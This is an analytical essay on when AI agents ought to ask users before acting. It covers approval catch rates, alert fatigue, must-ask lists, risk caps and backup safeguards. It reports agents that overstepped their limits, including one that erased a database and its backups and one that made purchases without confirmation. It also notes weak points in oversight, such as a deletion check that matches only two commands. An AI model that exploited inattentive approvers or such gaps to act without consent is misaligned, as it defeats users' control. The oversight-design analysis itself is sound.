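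This calculation optimistically assumes that the deletions the agent fails to recognise are no more dangerous than the rest. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy is likely to decide both that the deletion is safe and that the list doesn't cover it. If every dangerous deletion were among the 1% it missed, the list would prevent no disasters, even though the agent asked about the other 99%. The test deletions therefore need to include cases designed to fool the agent, such as live data in a folder labelled "test".

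## Allowing for users who approve without reading

The must-ask list lowers the file agent's risk over 400 deletions from 3.9% to 0.04% only if the user stops every wrong deletion the agent asks about. In a 2026 study, people stopped a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If the user stops wrong deletions at that rate, the risk is still 3.4%. The single-threshold rule also assumes the user stops every wrong action.

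### A threshold that includes the catch rate

The catch rate, r, is the share of wrong actions that a user stops when the agent asks about them. If the agent asks, the user spends c and still lets through a share 1 − r of the wrong actions:

expected loss after asking = c + (1 − r)pL

Asking is better than acting when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

rpL > c, or p > c/(rL)

Halving the catch rate therefore doubles the threshold. The table shows the effect for a $1 question.

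| Mistake | Loss | r = 100% | r = 50% | r = 13.6% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfiled report | $5 | 20% | 40% | Never ask | Never ask |
| Merged contracts | $30 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 25% | 67% |
| Deleted client records | $200,000 | 5 in a million | 10 in a million | 37 in a million | 100 in a million |

A careless user gets fewer warnings under the formula, which may seem perverse. Suppose a folder has a one-in-100,000 chance of holding the only copy of some client records, so that deleting it carries an expected loss of $2. The agent should ask a careful user first. But if the user catches 13.6% of errors, asking prevents only 27 cents of that loss, and by the formula the agent should delete the folder without asking. Deletion is no safer with this user, but a question is a poor safeguard, so the agent would do better to move the folder somewhere recoverable.

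Users also refuse actions they should have approved. If they wrongly refuse a share f of the right actions, and each is worth B, the agent should ask only when

rpL > c + (1 − p)fB

With f at 8% and B at $3, this adds up to 24 cents to the price of a question.

The lexicographic rule still requires the question, because any catch rate above zero lowers the chance of catastrophe. But the question prevents far fewer losses. In the earlier example of a million deletions, staff would spend the same 16,700 hours answering and still lose client records 0.86 times on average. At $1 a minute, that is about $7.4 million of staff time for each loss prevented.

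### How often people stop a dangerous command

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, the requests to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article gave 93%. Neither figure measures the share of wrong actions that users catch. If users refuse only wrong actions, the refusal rate is the share of actions that are wrong times the share of those that users catch. A refusal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of the actions are wrong and users catch them all, or that 30% are wrong and users catch one in ten.

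Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which actions are wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

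With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points in either direction. Whether the figure applies to other users is much less certain. The testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, and people protecting their own files might read more carefully. But the testers also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50.

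Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automatic check as the default. But it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would make little sense if even attentive reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors.

Other studies have found much higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports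 more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock.

| Study | Share of requests that were wrong | Share of wrong requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 67% |

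These studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that people look harder for errors when they keep finding them. Players of a game about catching bad commands also know what to look for. A designer therefore shouldn't take r from a study in which a third of the requests are bad. A clerk who supervises the file agent is in a worse position than Anthropic's testers, because the clerk might see thousands of harmless deletions before a dangerous one.

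How often people catch an error also depends on what the error is. Players of the game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but approved a harmless-looking command called "npm run analyze" 65% of the time, although the history above the prompt showed that it sent data to an outside server. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Some of those who allowed the call may have been happy for the agent to make it.

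A low catch rate also makes approvals weak evidence of what a user wants. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a deletion is wrong. Approval from a user who catches every error would lower that chance to zero, but approval from a user who catches 13.6% of errors lowers it only to 8.8%. This is a problem for an agent that learns from its user which folders are safe to delete, because 40 approvals may show mainly that the user was busy. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

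### Permission prompts and clarifying questions

All these figures come from permission prompts, and a clarifying question may get more attention. A permission prompt appears when the agent has already decided what to do, and the user can answer yes without reading it. If the agent asks "Just your local branches, or the shared ones too?", a yes doesn't answer the question, so the user has to read at least enough to choose.

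The best evidence for a difference comes from plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of them. If users reject only plans they don't want, they must catch at least 39% of the bad ones, even if every plan is bad. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 3% for permission prompts. But plans are longer and give the user more to disagree with, so part of the difference in rejections probably comes from p rather than r.

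Developers also seem to care more about whether an agent has understood them than about individual commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 65% step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while 34% step in because it is about to run a risky command. They also found that 57% want the agent to pause when instructions are ambiguous.

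Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with permission prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%). This may be because they rely on agents more, though the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

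Users may approve without reading because prompts often leave out what they need to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a short command that runs a script authorises whatever the script contains.

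None of this directly measures how often clarifying questions catch mistakes. They can also fail if the user picks the first option out of habit or the agent asks about the wrong thing. For example, a user who answers "local branches only" prevents one mistake, but doesn't stop the agent from using a faulty pattern that also matches branches still in use.

### How each extra question weakens the others

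If people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, a question costs safety as well as time. Suppose an extra question lowers the catch rate of later ones by d, and those later questions concern actions with a combined expected loss of S. The agent should ask the extra question only if

rpL > c + dS

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. Suppose the file agent will ask 20 more questions in a session, each about an action with an expected loss of $20, so that S is $400. An extra question at the start then adds 0.0024 × $400, or 96 cents, to the expected loss from those later actions. This raises the total cost of a $1 question to $1.96. At a catch rate of 17%, the extra question is worth asking only if the action it concerns has an expected loss above $11.53,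 compared with $5.88 if the question had no effect on later ones.

A rule that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks less, even if we ignore the user's time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this in a simulation with 125 agent actions, two thirds of them dangerous. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked about everything, 57% of the dangerous actions went through. When it asked only about the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones went through, including those it never asked about. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows what could happen with real reviewers but not how many requests they can handle.

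This is awkward for the lexicographic rule. If one more question about a trivial risk makes the user more likely to approve the deletion of client records later, the agent may have to skip that question to minimise the chance of catastrophe.

Hospitals and clinics have dealt with this problem for longer. Their software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of tests and vaccinations that are due. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. Earlier research found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts.

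If extra reminders cause the 30% drop, it is possible to work out when they become self-defeating. With n reminders in a visit, the number a clinician accepts is proportional to n × 0.7^(n − 1):

| Reminders per visit | Number accepted, relative to one reminder |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.20 |

On this calculation, a fourth reminder reduces the total number of reminders the clinician acts on. But the study compared different clinicians instead of changing how many reminders each one received, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop. Accepting a reminder also isn't the same as catching an error, because clinicians often have good reasons to override a reminder.

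Simple fatigue doesn't explain some of the study's results. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Repetition mattered more. Acceptance fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points. For the file agent, this suggests that asking again about a folder the user has already discussed may do more damage than asking about a new one.

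Users can also turn off the prompts, which reduces the catch rate to zero. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had let the agent act without prompting.

### Prompts that keep attention

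Research on computer security warnings also finds that people stop reading messages they see often, but the design of the message makes a large difference. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, asked people to dismiss the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. Halfway through, an irrelevant line of text changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. With an ordinary dialog, 14% followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and highlighting the text made almost no difference (15%). When people had to wait, move the mouse across the text or retype it before they could press "Yes", 44% to 74% pressed "No". The 872 people who finished the experiment were paid 50 cents to dismiss dialogs, so the percentages may not apply to people protecting something they value.

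Making people move the mouse across the text added only three to four seconds once they had learned how, and 58% of them noticed the change. If the same improvement applied to the file agent, a question would cost about $1.07 instead of $1, but the threshold for client records would fall from 36 in a million to about 9.

In a later experiment, reported in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how many times people saw the dialog before it changed. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third. With the two designs that forced people to interact with the text, repetition made no difference. This supports the idea that a clarifying question might hold attention better than a yes-or-no prompt, since the user also has to engage with the question to answer it.

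Changing a warning's appearance may also help. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-week field experiment in which people became much less likely to heed permission warnings on their devices. The drop was slower among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and they still heeded most of them at the end. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports a 20% improvement from such changes.

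A prompt can also help by giving the user better information. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, one group saw the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence stating what the action would do in light of earlier steps, such as send an attachment containing raw invoice rows when the user had allowed only totals. This group approved 24% of unsafe requests, compared with 55% for the group that saw an ordinary prompt. It also took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds rather than 16, and approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% rather than 92%.

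At $1 a minute, the extra 17 seconds cost 28 cents and raise the catch rate by 31 percentage points. Ignoring wrongly refused requests, the longer prompt is worth using when the expected loss is above about 91 cents. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the facts, because a third group that saw them as a plain chronological log approved 33% of unsafe requests, and the difference between that and 24% could be due to chance.

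Asking less often doesn't guarantee more careful answers. In Yan's study, some participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who had to approve everything. The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants who objected most to a kind of action could choose "never" and avoid being asked about it. But the result suggests choosing "ask" can feel like protection when it only postpones the decision. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between allowing and forbidding an action.

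Instead of borrowing a catch rate from these studies, a designer can measure r for the agent's own users by occasionally showing them a test prompt that proposes a plainly wrong deletion and does nothing if approved. If users refuse 14% of 200 such prompts, the true rate is probably between about 9% and 19%, which is precise enough to set a threshold. The test prompts take attention too, so a designer should spread them over many users and months.

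## Combining a must-ask list with a threshold

Once a designer has measured the catch rate, the agent can use the threshold formula for most decisions about when to ask. For permanent deletion, where the chance of error is too small to measure, the designer can add a must-ask list. The agent always asks before the few kinds of action on the list and applies the threshold to the rest.

The designer first sorts actions by kind and chooses the must-ask list, then assigns a harm value to the remaining errors and adjusts for the catch rate. Finally, the designer caps the risk and the number of questions in a session, and then checks the logs.

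### Sorting actions by kind

Sorting works best on features that ordinary software can detect, such as the command, the folder it affects and whether anything leaves the firm. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, in auto mode, now the default, the agent can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, since programmers can review and undo such edits with git. A separate model, the classifier, reviews most other actions. By default it blocks dozens of kinds, including mass deletion of cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

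Claude Code treats a few actions more strictly. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Commands that would delete the user's home folder or an entire disk trigger a separate prompt, which the user can't skip by writing a permission in advance. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command, and the agent carries on with other work instead of waiting.

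This last check looks for only two common deletion commands, so a different command could delete the same folder without a prompt. Anthropic warns that the check doesn't replace operating-system limits on what the agent can access.

When users write exceptions so broad that they cancel a must-ask rule, the actions on the list are badly sorted. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. Users probably write such broad rules when one category mixes harmless and dangerous actions and they have no easy way to allow only the harmless ones. Auto mode now ignores the broadest of these rules.

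### Choosing the must-ask list

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop, divides risky actions into three levels. The table adds a possible equivalent for the file agent.

| What the guide requires | Examples from the guide | For the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes over | Last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning | Deleting the backups |
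| The agent asks immediately before acting | Deleting data; making a payment; sending a message; changing who can see a file | Permanent deletion; sharing a folder outside the firm |
| Permission in the original request is enough | Moving, renaming or uploading files; logging in to a site the user named | Sorting and renaming |

When users approve requests without reading them, making the user take over has an advantage over asking, because changing a password absent-mindedly is harder than clicking "Yes". Taking over also requires more of the user's time, so it suits only rare actions.

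Permission also needs a scope. In Claude Code, a user who wants to allow a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, has to name the branch. Typing "you can force-push" isn't enough, and the permission normally covers one action. This strictness is justified because when Anthropic's staff examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, they found that in most cases it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent.

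An action belongs on the list if it could do harm above the designer's limit, the agent can't estimate the chance of that harm, and software can recognise the action. Listed actions should also be rare. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents that by default need approval for every action that can write data, though their builders can change this. Nearly every action the file agent takes writes data, so the same default would be as demanding for it as the literal lexicographic rule.

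A must-ask list can fail because the agent doesn't ask when it should. In February 2025, the NZ Herald published a reporter's account of how Operator, an early OpenAI agent, bought eggs without asking for confirmation, although OpenAI's rules required it before a purchase. The tip and fees alone came to $18.24. Later that year, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that Operator's successor asked in 91% of the test cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. For critical actions, such as making payments and changing who can open a document, the rate was between 99.9% and 100%.

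The difference matters a great deal for severe errors. Suppose the file agent makes ten permanent deletions a week, each with an expected loss of $200 if it doesn't ask, and the user catches every error the agent asks about. The expected loss is then $180 a week if the agent asks 91% of the time and $2 if it asks 99.9% of the time. A designer can find deletions the agent failed to ask about by comparing the log of deletions with the log of questions.

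A list that is too long fails differently. The agent asks as instructed, and the users approve nearly everything.

### Pricing everything else

For actions not on the list, the designer estimates L and sets the threshold as before. Some designers will want to lean towards caution without treating any harm as infinitely bad, and British safety law has long had a way to do this.

Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer must take a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. HSE converts both sides to money, so this is a trade-off, but it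 favours safety, and the employer has to show that the measure isn't worth taking.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry summary of HSE's view, puts the test as a formula. An employer can skip a measure if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no formula for the factor, but its inspectors use rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

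For the file agent, the cost is c and the benefit is the loss that a question prevents. If the user catches every error, a $1 question about the folder of apparent duplicates prevents 20 cents of expected loss, so the cost is 5 times the benefit. With a factor of 3 the agent may delete the folder without asking, and with a factor of 10 it has to ask. The arithmetic is the same as for giving extra weight to harm to clients. A factor of 10 changes the decision only when the expected loss is between 10 cents and $1, since below 10 cents the agent still doesn't have to ask, and above $1 it would ask anyway.

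A designer could get the same result by multiplying L by ten, but keeping the factor separate makes the estimate of L easier to check against experience. It also makes it harder to add the same caution twice, as a designer would by applying the factor to an L already chosen from the top of the plausible range. There is little reason to apply the factor to rework, where an error wastes only time.

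British practice also resembles a must-ask list combined with a threshold. HSE expects employers to follow established good practice wherever it exists, and doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation as grounds for ignoring it. The calculation is for cases that good practice doesn't cover. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, but said it didn't intend to change the principles it uses to decide which risks are tolerable.

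Comparing predicted with actual rework can reveal wrong estimates of harm. If the agent files 900 reports a week with a 1% chance of a $5 mistake, staff should spend about 45 minutes a week putting reports back. If they spend three hours, either the estimated chance of a mistake (p) or its estimated cost (L) is too low by a factor of four. Estimates that are too high are harder to notice because they lead to unnecessary questions, which look much like necessary ones where the user happened to approve the action.

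### Adjusting for the catch rate

The designer then multiplies the expected loss by r and drops the questions that are no longer worth the user's attention. Some of them become worth asking again if the agent groups them. OpenAI recommends combining several risky actions into one confirmation if they are imminent and well defined.

Suppose the file agent lists ten proposed contract mergers in one question that takes two minutes to answer, and each merger has an expected loss of $3. At a catch rate of 17%, the question prevents $5.10 of expected loss and costs $2 of the user's time. Ten separate questions would prevent no more loss and cost $10. Users may read a list of ten less carefully than a single item, but the grouped question is worth asking as long as they catch more than 6.7% of the errors.

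OpenAI's guide also tells agents to do as much of the task as possible before asking for confirmation. This is sensible for a payment or a deletion, since the user can see exactly what the agent is about to do, but it is bad advice for questions about what the user wants. Gulati and colleagues found that an answer about a task's goal could lose much of its value within the first third of the work. The file agent should therefore ask which date to sort by before it starts, and ask about permanent deletions at the end.

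If users approve test prompts, or approve a 40-word question within a second, the designer has overestimated the catch rate r. The designer should then lower r and rely more on safeguards that don't depend on the user.

### Capping risk and questions

The threshold applies to each action separately, so a designer may also want to limit the total chance of catastrophe in a session. Any such limit implies a weight for catastrophe relative to the user's attention, even if the designer never sets one explicitly.

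Let qᵢ be the chance that action i causes a catastrophe if the agent doesn't ask about it. A question about that action costs c, prevents an ordinary loss of Gᵢ and removes r × qᵢ of catastrophe risk. Its net cost for each unit of risk removed is therefore

(c − Gᵢ) / (r × qᵢ)

An agent that wants to meet the cap as cheaply as possible starts with the questions for which this figure is lowest, and stops when the total risk is within the cap. Let V be the figure for the last question it asks. The agent then asks about the actions for which the figure is at most V (except that it may stop partway through a group of ties), which is the same as asking when

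Gᵢ + r × qᵢ × V ≥ c

This is the single-threshold rule with a catastrophe counted as a harm of size V. Economists call V a shadow price because it follows from a constraint rather than being chosen directly.

Suppose the file agent has 1,110 permanent deletions to make. Ten each have a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying client records, 100 each have a one-in-100,000 chance and 1,000 each have a one-in-a-million chance. Each group adds 0.1% to the total risk, which is 0.3% if the agent never asks. The table assumes that a question costs $1, prevents no other loss and always gets a correct answer.

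| Cap on total risk | Questions | Risk removed by the last question | Implied price of losing the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.15% | 60 | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.05% | 610 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A designer who valued the records at $200,000 and used the threshold would have the agent ask 110 questions and accept a 0.1% risk. Someone who prefers to think about acceptable risk can start from the cap, but should then check whether the price it implies for the records is reasonable.

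The implied price changes with the workload. If the firm has twice as many deletions of each kind and keeps the cap at 0.15%, the agent has to ask 720 questions instead of 60, and the implied price rises from $100,000 to $1 million, even though a busy week doesn't make the records ten times as valuable. A fixed price is more consistent from week to week, but a cap protects better against an unexpectedly large job.

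Asking may also fail to bring the risk under a cap. At a catch rate of 17%, asking about all 1,110 deletions would reduce the total risk only from 0.3% to about 0.25%. To lower it further, the agent has to leave some folders alone or use a method it can undo.

Products tend to cap things that software can count. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A later version of OpenAI's guide tells developers to limit the number of steps, the time or the money an agent can use. Developers can set such caps without estimating probabilities, and caps would have helped the operator whose agent ran up a $6,531 cloud bill.

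Limits on questions need an exception for the must-ask list. Otherwise an agent could use up its questions on misfiled reports and then delete a folder without asking. Zhang and colleagues exempt mandatory confirmations from their limits for this reason or a similar one. The exempt questions still take the user's attention, so the designer should count them when estimating how tired they are.

If the agent reaches a cap in most sessions, the cap is too tight or the agent is running into problems too often. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If users keep opening new sessions to reset the count, the designer should apply the cap per user or per day instead.

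### Checking the logs

Near-total approval is the most obvious warning sign, but it can also mean that the agent is usually right. Suppose users have approved all 500 permanent deletions that the agent asked about. If they catch every error, the rule of three puts the error rate below 0.6%. If they catch only 17% of errors, the rate could be as high as 3.5%. Both figures are far above five in a million, so a run of approvals doesn't justify taking permanent deletion off the list, though it can be a good reason to stop asking about actions whose mistakes cost $5 to fix.

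Switching off prompts is a less ambiguous signal, since the user has decided that the questions as a whole aren't worth answering. The designer can check the log for the questions that came just before. If most were about renaming files, the designer should raise the threshold for asking about renaming, because a user who switches off all prompts to avoid trivial questions will also no longer be asked about client records.

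The record of questions doesn't include errors in actions the agent took without asking, so someone has to check a random sample of those actions to find them. A sample of 100 could show that an error rate the designer estimated at 1% is 10%, but it couldn't distinguish 1% from 2%.

Anthropic compared the outcomes of auto mode and manual approval. Among coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison is still more informative than an approval rate because it measures harmful actions.

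A designer's findings may justify a shorter list. The block rules Anthropic first described for auto mode stopped the agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. The current rules allow this by default, although the classifier still checks what the changes contain.

### One week of filing

The rules are easier to compare over a week. Suppose the file agent takes 1,000 actions that week, including ten deletions that are far riskier than deleting the folder of checked duplicates.

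| Action | Number | Chance of error | Loss | Expected loss for the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a report | 900 | 1% | $5 | $45 |
| Merging contracts | 90 | 10% | $30 | $270 |
| Permanently deleting a folder | 10 | 0.1% | $200,000 | $2,000 |

Each question costs $1. Under the literal lexicographic rule, the agent asks about all 1,000 actions, since any of them might somehow lead to disaster. Under the must-ask list, it asks only about the ten deletions. Under the threshold for perfect answers, it asks about the deletions and the contracts. The adjusted threshold accounts for the catch rate. The last three columns give the cost of the questions plus the remaining expected loss.

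| Rule | Questions | Catch rate 100% | 17% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | $2,315 | $2,315 | $2,315 |
| Literal lexicographic rule | 1,000 | $1,000 | $2,921 | $3,199 |
| Must-ask list only | 10 | $325 | $1,985 | $2,225 |
| Threshold for perfect answers | 100 | $145 | $2,029 | $2,302 |
| Adjusted threshold | 100, 10, 10 | $145 | $1,985 | $2,225 |

With perfect answers, the threshold is best, costing $180 less than the must-ask list because it also catches the contract errors. At a catch rate of 17%, a question about a contract prevents only 51 cents of loss, so the adjusted threshold drops all 90 contract questions and asks about the same ten deletions as the list.

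The catch rate probably depends on the rule as well. If users tire as Anthropic's testers did, the rate might stay near 17% for someone who answers ten questions a week but would probably fall to 5% for someone who answers 1,000. The adjusted threshold would then cost $1,985 and the literal rule $3,199, which is $884 more than never asking.

The literal rule is also worse at preventing catastrophe, which is its purpose. If the agent never asks, the chance of losing client records is 1% a week. The literal rule's thousand questions, with a 5% catch rate, reduce that to 0.95%, while ten questions with a 17% catch rate reduce it to 0.83%.

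The must-ask list is useful when the agent underestimates p. If the estimate is roughly right, the adjusted threshold leads to the same ten questions as the list. But if the agent puts the chance of a wrong deletion at one in a million when it is really one in 1,000, the threshold alone leads to no questions, and the week costs $2,315 at a 17% catch rate. Adding the list makes the agent ask about the ten deletions, which lowers the week's cost to $1,985.

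The list wastes a little under $10 a week if the low estimate is correct and saves $330 if it is wrong, so it is worth having if there is more than about a 3% chance that the estimate is wrong by this much. Models estimate the chances of rare events so badly that this condition is easily met.

A limit of ten questions a week would lead to the same choices at a 17% catch rate. With a user who catches everything, it would stop the agent from asking questions that cost $1 and prevent $3 of loss each. The limit would treat each question as if it cost at least $3, so it suits an inattentive user better than a careful one.

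### Ruling out disaster from a single mistake

At a catch rate of 17%, $1,660 of the week's $1,985 comes from wrong deletions that the user approves. Over a year, the firm has about a 35% chance of losing client records. No rule about when to ask can fix this, because the agent already asks about every dangerous deletion.

To guard against errors like this, aircraft designers have to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that the failure wouldn't cause a catastrophe. They also have to show that each possible catastrophe is extremely improbable, which *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on the American guidance, gives as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Meeting that threshold doesn't excuse a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

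The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this strictly. Some structural parts must pass tests showing that they can tolerate damage. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a designer generally can't assume that such a part will never fail just because it passed, since it could fail for other reasons. The ban has exceptions, including debris from a broken propeller, which separate rules cover. Too many things can happen in an evacuation for anyone to calculate a probability, so for evacuation equipment the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

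As with the lexicographic rule, no saving of money or convenience can justify a design that breaks this one. But it requires a second safeguard and allows a very small risk that both fail, rather than requiring designers to make the chance of catastrophe as small as possible, which would ground every aircraft. It also applies once, when engineers design the aircraft, so nobody has to stop and ask during the flight.

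The equivalent rule for the file agent is that no single misreading should be able to destroy client records. The agent that erased the course platform's database and visible backups with one command broke this rule. A question to the user is only a weak second safeguard if it fails 83% of the time.

The second safeguard may also have failed without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the American rules because the old ones allowed aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such combinations and make the necessary inspections mandatory.

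A firm's backup can fail in the same hidden way. Suppose it breaks on average once every 100 weeks, and somebody repairs it whenever an inspection finds it broken. With weekly inspections, it is broken about 0.5% of the time, and the expected loss from the ten deletions is about $10 a week. With an inspection every 50 weeks, it is broken about 21% of the time, and the expected loss is about $430 a week. The weekly inspection probably takes a few minutes, so it is a much better use of attention than most questions.

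The table compares several safeguards for the ten deletions, with the agent asking no questions about other actions. The assumed 83% catch rate for the automatic check comes from Anthropic's classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and it might differ for office files. The figures for the holding folder assume that one wrong deletion in ten goes unnoticed until the firm empties the folder.

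| Safeguard for the ten deletions | Cost of the week |
|---|---|
| Question to the user, 17% catch rate | $1,985 |
| Automatic check, no question | $655 |
| Holding folder, no question | $515 |
| Automatic check and holding folder | $349 |

These totals leave out storage, computing and the time staff lose when the check blocks a harmless action. In Anthropic's tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The last row also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic if the same confusing folder name could cause both the check and the staff to make a mistake.

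The firm eventually has to empty the holding folder, which deletes the files permanently, so this step belongs on the must-ask list. The agent could ask once a month, listing each file in the folder and who last opened it. This would replace about 40 separate questions, and the user is more likely to read a question that comes only once a month.
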